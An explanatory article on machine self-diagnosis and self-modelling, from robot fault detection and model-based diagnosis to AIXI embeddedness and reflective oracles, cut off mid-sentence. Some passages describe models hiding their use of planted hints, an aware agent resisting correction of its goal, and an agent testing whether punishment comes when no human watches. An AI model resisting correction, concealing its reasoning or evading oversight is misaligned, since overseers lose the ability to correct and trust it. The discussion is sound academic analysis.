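# Machine Meta-Awareness and Self-Diagnosis

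## What it means for a machine to model its own defects

A machine diagnoses itself when it finds that something in its own working differs from what it or its builders had assumed. Research on self-diagnosis comes from robotics, the engineering of self-adapting software, older AI work on programs that reason about their own reasoning, and, more recently, experiments in which researchers ask language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) to describe themselves.

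A simple case is a four-legged walking robot that loses the lower half of one leg. The robot plans its steps with a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. Its predictions depend partly on the floor and partly on the robot's own body, such as the number and length of its legs and the position of its joints. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own body, sensors, computation or behaviour, in a form it can use for prediction. After the accident, the robot's self-model still represents four whole legs. The world model predicts that a normal step will tilt the body by, say, 3 degrees, but when the robot takes the step, its tilt sensor reads 11. The *residual* is the difference between the prediction and the observation, here 8 degrees.

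A pebble could cause a single odd reading. If the residual returns whenever the robot puts weight on that leg, the more likely explanation is a *defect*, or fault, meaning a lasting difference between how a system works and how it, or its designer, takes it to work. On this definition, a defect is always relative to some description. The short leg is a defect because the self-model describes a long one. Fitting a new leg or correcting the self-model would remove the difference, and the robot can do only the second. This doesn't repair the leg, but a planner with the correct leg length can search for a gait that works with the short leg, and roboticists have built a machine that does this.

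### Where a defect can lie

An 8-degree residual could mean that the leg is short, or that the tilt sensor has slipped on its mount and reads 8 degrees too high while the robot walks normally. Both are defects of the *body and sensors*, but they call for opposite responses, because a robot with a slipped sensor should keep walking as before.

The robot's body may also be sound while its *world model* is wrong about something outside it, for example if it treats a soft carpet as a hard floor. The residual could look much the same. If the robot accounts for the carpet by shortening the leg in its self-model, the self-model becomes wrong too, and the error in the world model remains.

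Another kind of defect lies in the *reasoning procedure*, the steps that lead from models and observations to a conclusion or a plan. A planner may stop its search too early even when every stored fact is right. Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* gives the example of Meta-AQUA, a program that reads stories and tries to explain the unusual events in them. The program keeps a trace of the decisions it makes while building an explanation. When the explanation fails, a learning component searches the trace for the cause and uses the result to set goals for further learning. The component is looking for a fault in the program's own processing, which studying the story more closely would not reveal.

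That leaves *learned dispositions*, the tendencies a system acquires in training that no one wrote down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a model's prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. The defect in such a case is the difference between what the model does and the account that the model, or its developer, would give of it. The network itself has not malfunctioned, since it computes what its weights determine and there is no specification of its habits for it to violate.

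### Meta-awareness

A system can have any of these defects without representing how good its models are. *Meta-awareness* is a system's representation of the state and reliability of its own modelling, as distinct from its model of the world. To be useful, it needs both monitoring and control. Cox and Raja arrange these in levels. Events happen in the environment at the ground level, the agent reasons about them and picks actions at the object level, and it reasons about that reasoning at the meta level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries decisions back down. Their standard example of control is a planner that always has a current best plan and must keep deciding whether the expected gain from more planning is worth the delay. For the walking robot, monitoring would mean recording that its predictions about the left hind leg have become unreliable, and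 control would mean halting the walk to make test movements.

Many systems can monitor themselves but cannot change what they monitor. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors but cannot alter the processes it watches. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, an account of a 2004 meeting held by the US Defense Department's research agency, point out that an operating system both monitors its internal processes and intervenes in them, without any general reasoning. They reserve the term "explicit self-awareness" for a system whose self-model is in a form that its general reasoning can use. Many machines track their battery level, but only one with explicit self-awareness could conclude that its battery gauge is wrong.

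A machine's ability to model its own defects does not imply consciousness. Li and colleagues define awareness by function, as the capacity to represent and reason about one's own states, capabilities and surroundings. They set subjective experience aside because nobody can yet test for it. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) also takes this approach and adds a practical reason. Awareness varies by degree and along several dimensions, so an evaluator can compare a swarm of drones with a medical image classifier, whereas debates on consciousness tend to treat it as either present or absent.

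A confidence score is not meta-awareness either. An image classifier may give lower scores to the pictures it gets wrong merely because blurred pictures produce both errors and low scores. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that confidence can track accuracy using only first-order evidence, meaning evidence about the task, without any representation of the system's own processing. The difference matters in practice because the slipped tilt sensor's readings may agree to within a tenth of a degree, and so produce a very confident estimate, even though they are all 8 degrees off.

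"Situational awareness" is a third related concept. In aviation and robotics, it means an accurate picture of the surroundings and how they may change. AI safety researchers often use it more narrowly, for a model's knowledge that it is an AI system and, for instance, that it is being tested rather than in ordinary use. A language model could know all of this and still have no information about its own faults. Finding a fault doesn't require such knowledge either, since the robot can find its broken leg without any representation of what a robot is.

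### Privileged access and introspection

An engineer with the robot's commands and sensor readings could work out that its leg is short as well as the robot can, and perhaps better. Self-diagnosis of this kind is ordinary inference applied to oneself. *Privileged access*, by contrast, is a system's use of information about itself that an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without watching her own behaviour.

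Researchers disagree about how much access to its own states a model needs in order to introspect, and whether that access must be better than an outsider's. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly reports that she has a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection, although anyone in the room could have read the thermometer and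 reported the fever.

Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it informs the system about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge could infer them using the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because someone with a full copy of a neural network could in principle recompute everything inside it, so without the limit no network would ever have an advantage over its examiners. When the researchers applied this standard to a model's estimate of its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, they found no such advantage.

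*Introspection* in the weak sense is reporting on one's own internal states through privileged access. Singh and colleagues give the minimal example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) passes a threshold. The strong sense also requires a representation that is *about* those states. A system would introspect in this sense if it reported "my answer was a guess" because it held a representation of how it had reached the answer.

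Singh and colleagues insist on the strong sense, and the threshold rule is part of their argument that accuracy cannot establish it. The rule might detect tampering very reliably without representing the network's states as such. They compare the strong sense to *reflection* in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Every network uses its activations, but whether any network also forms descriptions of them is a question about its internal organisation, which counting correct reports will not settle.

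Researchers do not agree on what "introspection" means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word for access to internal states and uses "self-modelling" for a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes prediction central, defining introspection as reasoning over the model's own policy, the rule that maps situations to behaviour. This disagreement explains some of the dispute over evidence. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models have privileged access to their policies, while Singh and colleagues judge the evidence for introspection in the strong sense insufficient. Both could be right, because a model that silently works out its own likely answer gains inside information without needing to represent its internal states. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the results on privileged access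 as mixed.

Privileged access is at most a convenience for a robot with a broken leg. It could matter much more for learned dispositions, because a habit that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up in any record an outsider has.

### Where the idea came from

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he noted that machines rarely had beliefs about their own beliefs, but that programs would need them to reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it. He also observed that people can often fix a faulty program by diagnosing the problem as a false belief, then examining only enough detail to find what produced it. An error in a machine's self-model is, in this sense, a false belief about the machine itself.

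Sixteen years later McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, listed what a robot should be able to observe about itself. The list includes the position of its limbs, the state of its power supply, its goals and intentions, and how it arrived at its current beliefs, so that it can evaluate them critically and answer the question "Why don't I believe P?" Another item, recognizing that it does not know something, is harder. To conclude that it does not know a certain telephone number and cannot deduce it, the robot must establish that the number does not follow from its beliefs. Everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, so the robot must also establish that its beliefs are consistent, and Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving that entirely within its own theory. McCarthy therefore settled for the conditional conclusion that the number does not follow if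 the robot's beliefs are consistent.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) sketched a logical language for such facts. In a version dated 2002, he wrote that programs with much introspective consciousness "do not yet exist".

Besides Meta-AQUA, there was the Meta-Cognitive Loop, a University of Maryland design that Amir and colleagues summarise. A program built on it monitors for deviations from its expectations, assesses the type of anomaly and which strategies might deal with it, then applies one or more of them while it continues monitoring. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. In one study, even a minimal version of the loop improved their performance significantly. In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) still treat recording a system's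 reasoning in explicit form and then inspecting the record as the key characteristic of the approach.

Software engineers reached a similar idea through psychology. *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2011) starts from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's five-level scale of self-awareness. At the top level, an organism can reason about an abstract representation of itself, which permits "meta-self-awareness", the awareness that one is self-aware. *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (Chen, Faniyi and colleagues, 2014) turned that into an engineering definition. A computing node is meta-self-aware if it has knowledge of its own levels of awareness and of how elaborately it exercises them, which lets it weigh their benefits and drawbacks and switch algorithms.

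*Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (Ghahremani and Giese, 2021) describes a simulated news website that must adapt to its traffic. The site has several planners, ranging from quick and crude to slow and thorough. A higher-level component chooses between them using estimates of how long each will take and how good its plan will be. If delays and poor content occur together, it can limit planning to the delays first. Those estimates are a self-model, but a modest one, since they describe limits the engineers already knew about.

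### Five conditions

Anderson and Oates (2007), in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, ask which systems and environments benefit from adding a metacognitive component to a cognitive one, and what the benefit is. For defects, the question is whether a system that models its own faults ends up with a better model of itself. At least five conditions must hold for it to do so.

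1. The system can represent itself as faulty. If a programmer has written the leg lengths into the robot's self-model as constants, no setting of the model corresponds to a short leg, and every residual has to end up as noise or as a property of the floor.
2. It can notice the fault and locate it. The residual must stand out from ordinary sensor error, and there must be some movement for which a short leg and a slipped sensor predict different readings.
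3. A better model is among its candidates. Suppose the robot can vary the lengths of its legs but not the stiffness of its joints. When a knee seizes up, the best it can do is find the leg length that imitates a seized knee most closely.
4. The same fault does not spoil its way of choosing. A robot that scores candidate self-models against a slipped tilt sensor will give the top score to a body that really would tilt by 11 degrees. More data from the same sensor will only make the wrong choice firmer.
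5. The facts it reports are the cause of its account of itself.

In the robot, the last of these takes almost no extra work, because the table of leg lengths that an operator reads can be the same table that the planner uses. There is no such guarantee with a language model, which produces a description of its own faults in the same way it produces any other text. A plausible description may come from what people have written about the faults of language models in general. Such a description may be true, but the model would produce the same one if the fault were gone.

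## Giving an agent a world model that includes itself

A robot whose leg lengths are constants in its code cannot represent a shortened leg, but a programmer can easily fix this by turning the constants into variables. The problem is harder when the part that may fail does the reasoning. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of agents that are part of the world they act in, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that such an agent has to treat itself as another physical object, with parts that can be altered. AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, does not do this.

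### AIXI and the anvil

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and moves weight towards the programs that predict well. AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step it sends out an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its forecast of the percepts is a weighted sum over all the environments ν that it considers possible:

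ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e‖a)

AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing the best action at every later step. The double bar in the formula separates the agent from the world. Each environment in the sum predicts percepts *given* the actions, but none predicts the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist for this reason and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

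Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), which draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical approximation of AIXI that runs on a laboratory computer and controls a robot arm, with an anvil in reach. The agent can learn that anvils crush metal cases. It can also learn that its camera sometimes fails, since the camera is part of the environment that its hypotheses describe. But it cannot hold the hypothesis that it will stop choosing good actions if its computer is crushed, because its formula computes every future action as the best response to a perfectly remembered past. It might therefore drop the anvil on its own computer to see what happens, and Bensinger suggests that it would probably expect to keep perceiving the laboratory.

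In the dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI proposes repairs. One is a scanner that reads the states of the agent's own transistors and feeds them to the agent as input. Bensinger answers that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's output very well but would still compute its future actions as if nothing could corrupt its memories. Another repair is to punish the agent a little whenever it lifts the anvil. This trains the agent to predict what its programmers consider dangerous, so the training doesn't protect it against a hazard they haven't thought of. The agent may also notice that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

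In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop the assumption that an agent's memory is perfect and treat that memory as part of the environment, which can therefore modify it. They show that in some environments of this kind, only an agent that behaves truly at random can be optimal.

### Bridge hypotheses

A world model that includes the agent has to connect physical objects, such as transistors and tilted robots, to the data the agent receives, such as a number on an input line. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger, again working from Yudkowsky's ideas, uses the term *bridge hypothesis* for a rule that links physical states to the agent's data. The agent can assign this hypothesis a probability and revise it like any other belief.

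His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, whose data are colours that arrive in groups of four. Cai assumes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. The other tiles are white, black or grey and change according to fixed local rules. The four colours in each group show the tiles to the south, west, north and east. White tiles normally look yellow, black ones cyan and grey ones magenta. The northern tile looks yellow in the first two groups, cyan in the third and yellow again in the fourth.

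Under hypothesis A, the colours Cai sees are accurate, so the northern tile really did turn black for one step. This requires physical laws with exceptions, under which a tile changes differently depending on what lies on either side of it. Under hypothesis B, there is a single law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and a defect in Cai's northern sensor makes grey tiles there look black. The physics is simpler under hypothesis B because the irregularity is in the bridge instead of the world. Both hypotheses fit all the data so far, but they predict different colours later on, so Cai can eventually find out which is better.

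The walking robot with the slipped tilt sensor is in the same situation. If its software treats the sensor reading as the actual tilt, a reading of 11 degrees means the body has tilted 11 degrees, which only a short leg or an uneven floor can explain. Software that represents the reading as the tilt plus an unknown offset can also consider that the body has tilted 3 degrees and the sensor is off by 8.

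Bensinger notes that if the bridge can be arbitrarily complex, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked to some experience in its own elaborate way. If the agent instead insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own data. The agent therefore has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics. Bensinger rejects the shortcut of building in a fixed bridge, because the designers are not certain how the machine's data arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change.

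Bridges can also link an agent's computations to the hardware that runs them. People learned about their own hardware by opening the heads of others who resembled them, finding brains, and inferring that they had brains too. AIXI can model human brains as well as it can model anything else, but it has no hypothesis in which it is itself such an object.

### Could an agent learn this without special design?

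In a comment on Bensinger's essay *Bridge Collapse* (2014), V_V argued that the anvil story mixes up two problems. The first is learning by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. Every learner has this problem, whatever it believes about itself, and V_V doubted that it had a general solution beyond supervision or prior knowledge of the particular environment. The second is making decisions when actions may modify the agent, which V_V thought was easier. AIXI cannot represent itself because it is incomputable and considers only computable environments, but a computable agent could represent itself as part of the environment. A clever enough agent will learn a model of itself if that helps it predict, provided it survives the learning. V_V pointed out that humans start out as intuitive dualists, yet even people who profess a belief in souls know that drugs and head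 injuries affect thinking.

Bensinger conceded that if a crude fix made AIXI's false beliefs harmless in practice, there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted that such a fix exists, because an agent needs to know much more about the physical conditions of its computation than just when it will die. Yudkowsky added that the issue is central to any system that modifies itself, since such a system must have a model of how it works.

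Even a computable agent may be unable to model itself exactly. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most time *t*. Bensinger points out in a dialogue that running AIXItl itself takes roughly *t* · 2ˡ steps, since it must try all those programs, so an exact copy of AIXItl is too big to be one of its own hypotheses. V_V's argument still holds if a rough self-model is good enough, as it is for a robot that needs only the lengths of its legs. The argument leaves open whether the agent's decision rule will use the self-model at all.

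### Two ways to value a policy

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) show that the decision rule matters even when an agent's beliefs about itself are correct. They later replaced this report with a paper on reward tampering. In the report's model, the environment can rewrite the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, between steps. Everitt and Hutter compare two ways to calculate the value of a policy at time *t*. In both, *u* is the agent's utility, and "do" means that the calculation sets the policy directly and works out the consequences.

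- Self-corruption aware: E[*u* | do(πₜ = π)]. The agent adopts the policy now, and later events may change it.
- Self-corruption unaware: E[*u* | do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = … = π)]. The agent follows the policy forever, whatever happens to it.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point a day for sorting parcels and has 100 days left to run. On the first day it can install a program that pays five extra points but replaces its goal, so that from the second day it never sorts another parcel. The unaware calculation counts 100 days of sorting either way, so installing the program is worth 105 points and refusing it is worth 100. The aware calculation gives 6 points for installing and 100 for refusing. The robot may know exactly what the program does in both cases, but only the aware calculation uses the new goal to predict what the robot will do on the remaining 99 days.

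The robot measures the loss by its current utility function, and the calculation includes no test of whether that function is a good one. If the designers gave the robot the wrong goal and later try to correct it, an aware robot scores the correction the same way it scores the harmful program, and so has a reason to resist. Awareness therefore gives an agent a reason to protect its goal from future corruption, but also a reason to keep a goal that is already defective.

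An unaware agent will let its designers correct it, which Everitt and Hutter count as an advantage. It will even let them turn it into an aware agent, whereas an aware agent would resist the reverse change. But an unaware agent has no reason to guard against hackers or to improve itself, since it doesn't take into account that better hardware would improve its future choices. And if it has built helper machines, correcting the main agent may leave the helpers with the old goal.

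An agent whose world model includes itself won't necessarily protect every part of itself. If it maximises the reward signal it receives, it has no reason to preserve the function that computes the reward, because a high reward counts the same whichever function produced it. To give it a reason, its designers must also make it evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

Everitt and Hutter classify some common learning algorithms as aware or unaware. Off-policy algorithms, which value an action by assuming the agent will act optimally afterwards, are usually unaware. On-policy algorithms, which estimate the value of the agent's actual behaviour, appear to be aware in at least some settings.

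### Predicting oneself without contradiction

An agent that models itself can also use the model to predict what it will do, and then react to the prediction. Suppose a machine looks up a forecast of whether it will output 0 or 1, then outputs the other digit. Any definite forecast it looks up will be wrong. This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

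*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show that the same problem arises without deliberate contrariness. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first settles on heads and the second predicts this, the second plays tails, but then the first, predicting that, should have played tails as well. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

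Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question asks whether the probability that a program M outputs 1 is greater than a number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

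Suppose the contrary machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random, so the contradiction disappears. The machine's forecast of its own output is then correct, but only as a probability.

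An agent can also choose its actions this way. To decide between actions 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can choose by asking the oracle a single question, without simulating itself. When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could do better by changing strategy alone.

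No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle. If one could, the contrary machine could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes, instead of merely querying it, and reliably do the opposite of the likelier answer, which would bring the contradiction back. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does prove that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right answers but cannot determine when an estimate is close enough.

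Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless consider limit computability better than anything known for AIXI itself, and they consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. Its serious limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the theory treats an agent that improves itself, for which extra computing power should be valuable.

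### Joint AIXI

A simpler way to put AIXI into its own world model is to remove the double bar and have one hypothesis explain both percepts and actions. AI theorists had generally assumed that this would fail. In a post on the forum LessWrong introducing the paper written with Hutter, Wyeth (2025) reported looking for but not finding a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent.

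Wyeth and Hutter studied *joint AIXI*, an agent that applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, so its own actions count as evidence about which program is generating the history. Joint AIXI chooses those actions by a calculation more complex than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes them correctly. This is called misspecification: the truth lies outside the set of candidate models. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

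Joint AIXI can then fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the action just taken. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. This cannot happen to ordinary AIXI, because its sum includes the copying environment with some fixed weight *w*, which keeps the probability from falling below *w*.

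The result adapts an earlier theorem about Solomonoff induction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Their adversary, as Kusum (2026) describes it in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the unpredictable half of the sequence. It chooses these bits so that, infinitely often, the forecast for the next bit falls short of certainty by at least some fixed amount.

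A small correction called *normalisation* changes the outcome. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture print a few symbols and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the probability of the correct next percept approaches one in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with an element of chance, but the question is open.

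Neither theorem settles whether joint AIXI would behave well. In practice its own policy picks its actions, so it may never choose the ones that make it fail. The positive theorem is about predicting percepts in the long run and doesn't limit the mistakes made along the way, so an agent could still drop an anvil on itself before its predictions converge.

### Agents with themselves among their hypotheses

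Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle defeats the adversary. The proof constructs a rival predictor that predicts percepts with the rule "the percept repeats the action" and copies the reflective predictor's forecasts for actions. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such rival among its hypotheses, because its forecasts are harder to compute than any of them. With a reflective oracle, the rival is one of the hypotheses. A universal predictor's total loss relative to any of its hypotheses, measured in log probability, has a fixed limit that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. Both predictors make the same forecasts for actions, so the rival can gain only on percepts. Because this gain is limited, the reflective predictor's probability for the correct percept must approach one.

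The proof also works for rules that specify only a probability, such as the rule that the percept repeats the action nine times out of ten. This case is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction with normalisation.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the approach to complete agents, which predict their own actions along with their percepts. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes how the agent and its environment develop together. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains the agent, and harder still when it also contains other agents who are predicting that agent. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to prove that agents can meet the condition with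 a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, likewise gives all the players in a game a shared oracle so that they can reason consistently about each other's strategies.

An agent of this kind can consider a universe in which a falling anvil changes what it does next. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will favour universes whose agents resemble each other, because such universes take less information to describe. If the agent saw an anvil crush a similar machine, it could then treat this as evidence of what an anvil would do to it, which is the inference Bensinger found missing in AIXI. V_V's other problem remains, since an agent with the right hypothesis may still make a fatal mistake before it has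 enough evidence to favour that hypothesis.

### Leaving the self out on purpose

Steven Byrnes instead proposed a system whose world model contains no concept of "me", in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he labelled preliminary brainstorming. The system would learn to predict data about the world, such as the contents of the internet. To find a cure for cancer, its operators would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it described. If the system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn about the project from the news, but it would not conclude that it was that project. Byrnes argued that a system with no knowledge of being a physical thing would have no motive to preserve itself or manipulate anyone.

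In the comments, a critic accepted that such a system would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knows how to build one. A predictor whose outputs affect the world can often predict better if it has a model of itself, so ordinary training may produce a self-model unintentionally. Byrnes had given Solomonoff induction as a clear example of a self-unaware system but withdrew it. The procedure selects a program that predicts well, and he wrote in his correction that it was "not so obvious" whether that program contains a self-model. Like V_V's objection, the critic's rests on the point that a useful self-model tends to appear whether or not the designer provides for it.

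Byrnes thought his system could still help improve itself if its operators described it in the third person and asked how scientists might make such a machine better. It could find faults in that machine as in any other. But if one of those faults were distorting its own forecasts, it could not connect the fault to the resulting errors and would have to explain them as facts about the world.

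## Noticing a fault and finding where it lies

A system that can represent its own faults still has to detect them. The first evidence is usually a residual, such as the walking robot's 8 degrees of unexpected tilt. Predictions are never exact, so even a fault-free system produces residuals. An engineer therefore has to set an *alarm threshold*, the size at which a residual counts as a sign of a fault.

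### Setting the threshold

Suppose the tilt residuals of an undamaged walking robot follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so about 95% lie within 4 degrees of zero. A short leg moves the centre of the curve to 8 degrees. The owner of a large fleet has every robot take one test step each morning, and one robot in a thousand has a short leg. Damaged robots then take 100 of every 100,000 test steps.

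| Alarm threshold | Short legs found | Short legs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 98 | 2 | 4,545 | 2% |
| 6 degrees | 84 | 16 | 270 | 24% |
| 8 degrees | 50 | 50 | 6 | 89% |

The lowest threshold catches almost every short leg, but about 98% of its alarms come from undamaged robots, because undamaged robots outnumber damaged ones 999 to 1. A threshold of 8 degrees gives hardly any false alarms but misses half the damage. The best choice depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a needless inspection.

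Because a defect lasts, a robot can also take more steps before it decides. Averaging the residual over four steps halves the standard deviation to 1 degree if the errors are independent. A threshold of 4 degrees then gives about 6 false alarms in 100,000 tests and misses almost no short legs. Averaging does not help against a soft carpet, which tilts the robot the same way at every step.

### Disagreement between models

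A residual is available only after the robot moves, which is too late if that movement sends it down a flight of stairs. To get a warning beforehand, engineers can train an *ensemble*, a group of models for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data, and compare their predictions. On a familiar floor, five models might predict tilts between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees. On loose gravel, their predictions might range from 1 to 9 degrees, because the training data include too little gravel to make the models agree. A wide spread suggests that the prediction is unreliable, but it doesn't mean that anything has broken. Developers can similarly estimate a language model's confidence by sampling several answers to one question and counting how many agree.

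The spread of the predictions reflects only the errors that differ between models. Suppose model *i* is wrong by *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is the same for every model and *e*ᵢ is that model's own error. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels *b*, so the spread does not depend on *b*. Adding more models makes the average of the individual errors smaller but does not change *b*.

If engineers trained all five models on data from a slipped tilt sensor, all five would predict a reading of about 11 degrees. The sensor would read 11, so the disagreement among the models and the residual would both be close to zero, and neither would reveal the slip. The robot would need evidence that doesn't depend on that sensor, such as a reading from a technician's spirit level.

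### Diagnosis from a description of the parts

An alarm does not identify the faulty part. Two papers from 1987 set out a general method for finding it. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) worked out the logic, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine. Some earlier programs, such as the medical system MYCIN, relied on experts' rules of thumb linking symptoms to problems. The 1987 method needs only a description of how the parts fit together and how each part behaves when it works, and it makes no assumption about what a broken part does.

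Reiter writes AB(*c*) for "component *c* is abnormal". A set of components Δ is a *diagnosis* if the following statements are consistent when taken together, and if this is not true of any smaller set within Δ:

- the description of the system;
- the observations;
- AB(*c*) for every component in Δ;
- not AB(*c*) for every other component.

Both papers use a small circuit that Reiter credits to Davis. It has three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2), and it should work as follows:

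- M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and outputs X = 6.
- M2 multiplies 2 by 3 and outputs Y = 6.
- M3 multiplies 2 by 3 and outputs Z = 6.
- A1 adds X and Y and outputs F = 12.
- A2 adds Y and Z and outputs G = 12.

A technician measures the two final outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. Each of the five components may be working or faulty, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The number doubles with every extra component, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

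The shortcut is to look for *conflict sets*, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. The first is {M1, M2, A1}, because F would be 12 if all three worked, and it is not.

The second conflict set depends on G, even though G has the correct value. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 works too, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 also works, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. M2 is not in the set because we never assumed that it works.

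At least one component in each conflict set must be faulty. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is *minimal* if removing any of its members would leave some conflict set without one. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. M1 and A1 each belong to both conflict sets, so either could explain everything alone. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a partner from the second. The partner must be M3 or A2, since M1 and A1 would make M2 unnecessary. That gives four diagnoses:

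- {M1}: M1 outputs 4 instead of 6.
- {A1}: A1 adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10.
- {M2, M3}: M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8.
- {M2, A2}: M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12.

### Choosing the next measurement

The technician cannot separate these four diagnoses by reasoning further about the same two outputs, so she needs another measurement. Suppose she measures X, the output of M1. If X is 4, M1 is faulty and its fault alone explains both outputs. If X is 6, {M1} is ruled out and the other three diagnoses remain. If X is anything else, M1 is faulty but cannot be the only faulty part, and the diagnoses become {M1, A1}, {M1, M2, M3} and {M1, M2, A2}.

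The General Diagnostic Engine chooses measurements by *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th candidate explanation, the entropy is

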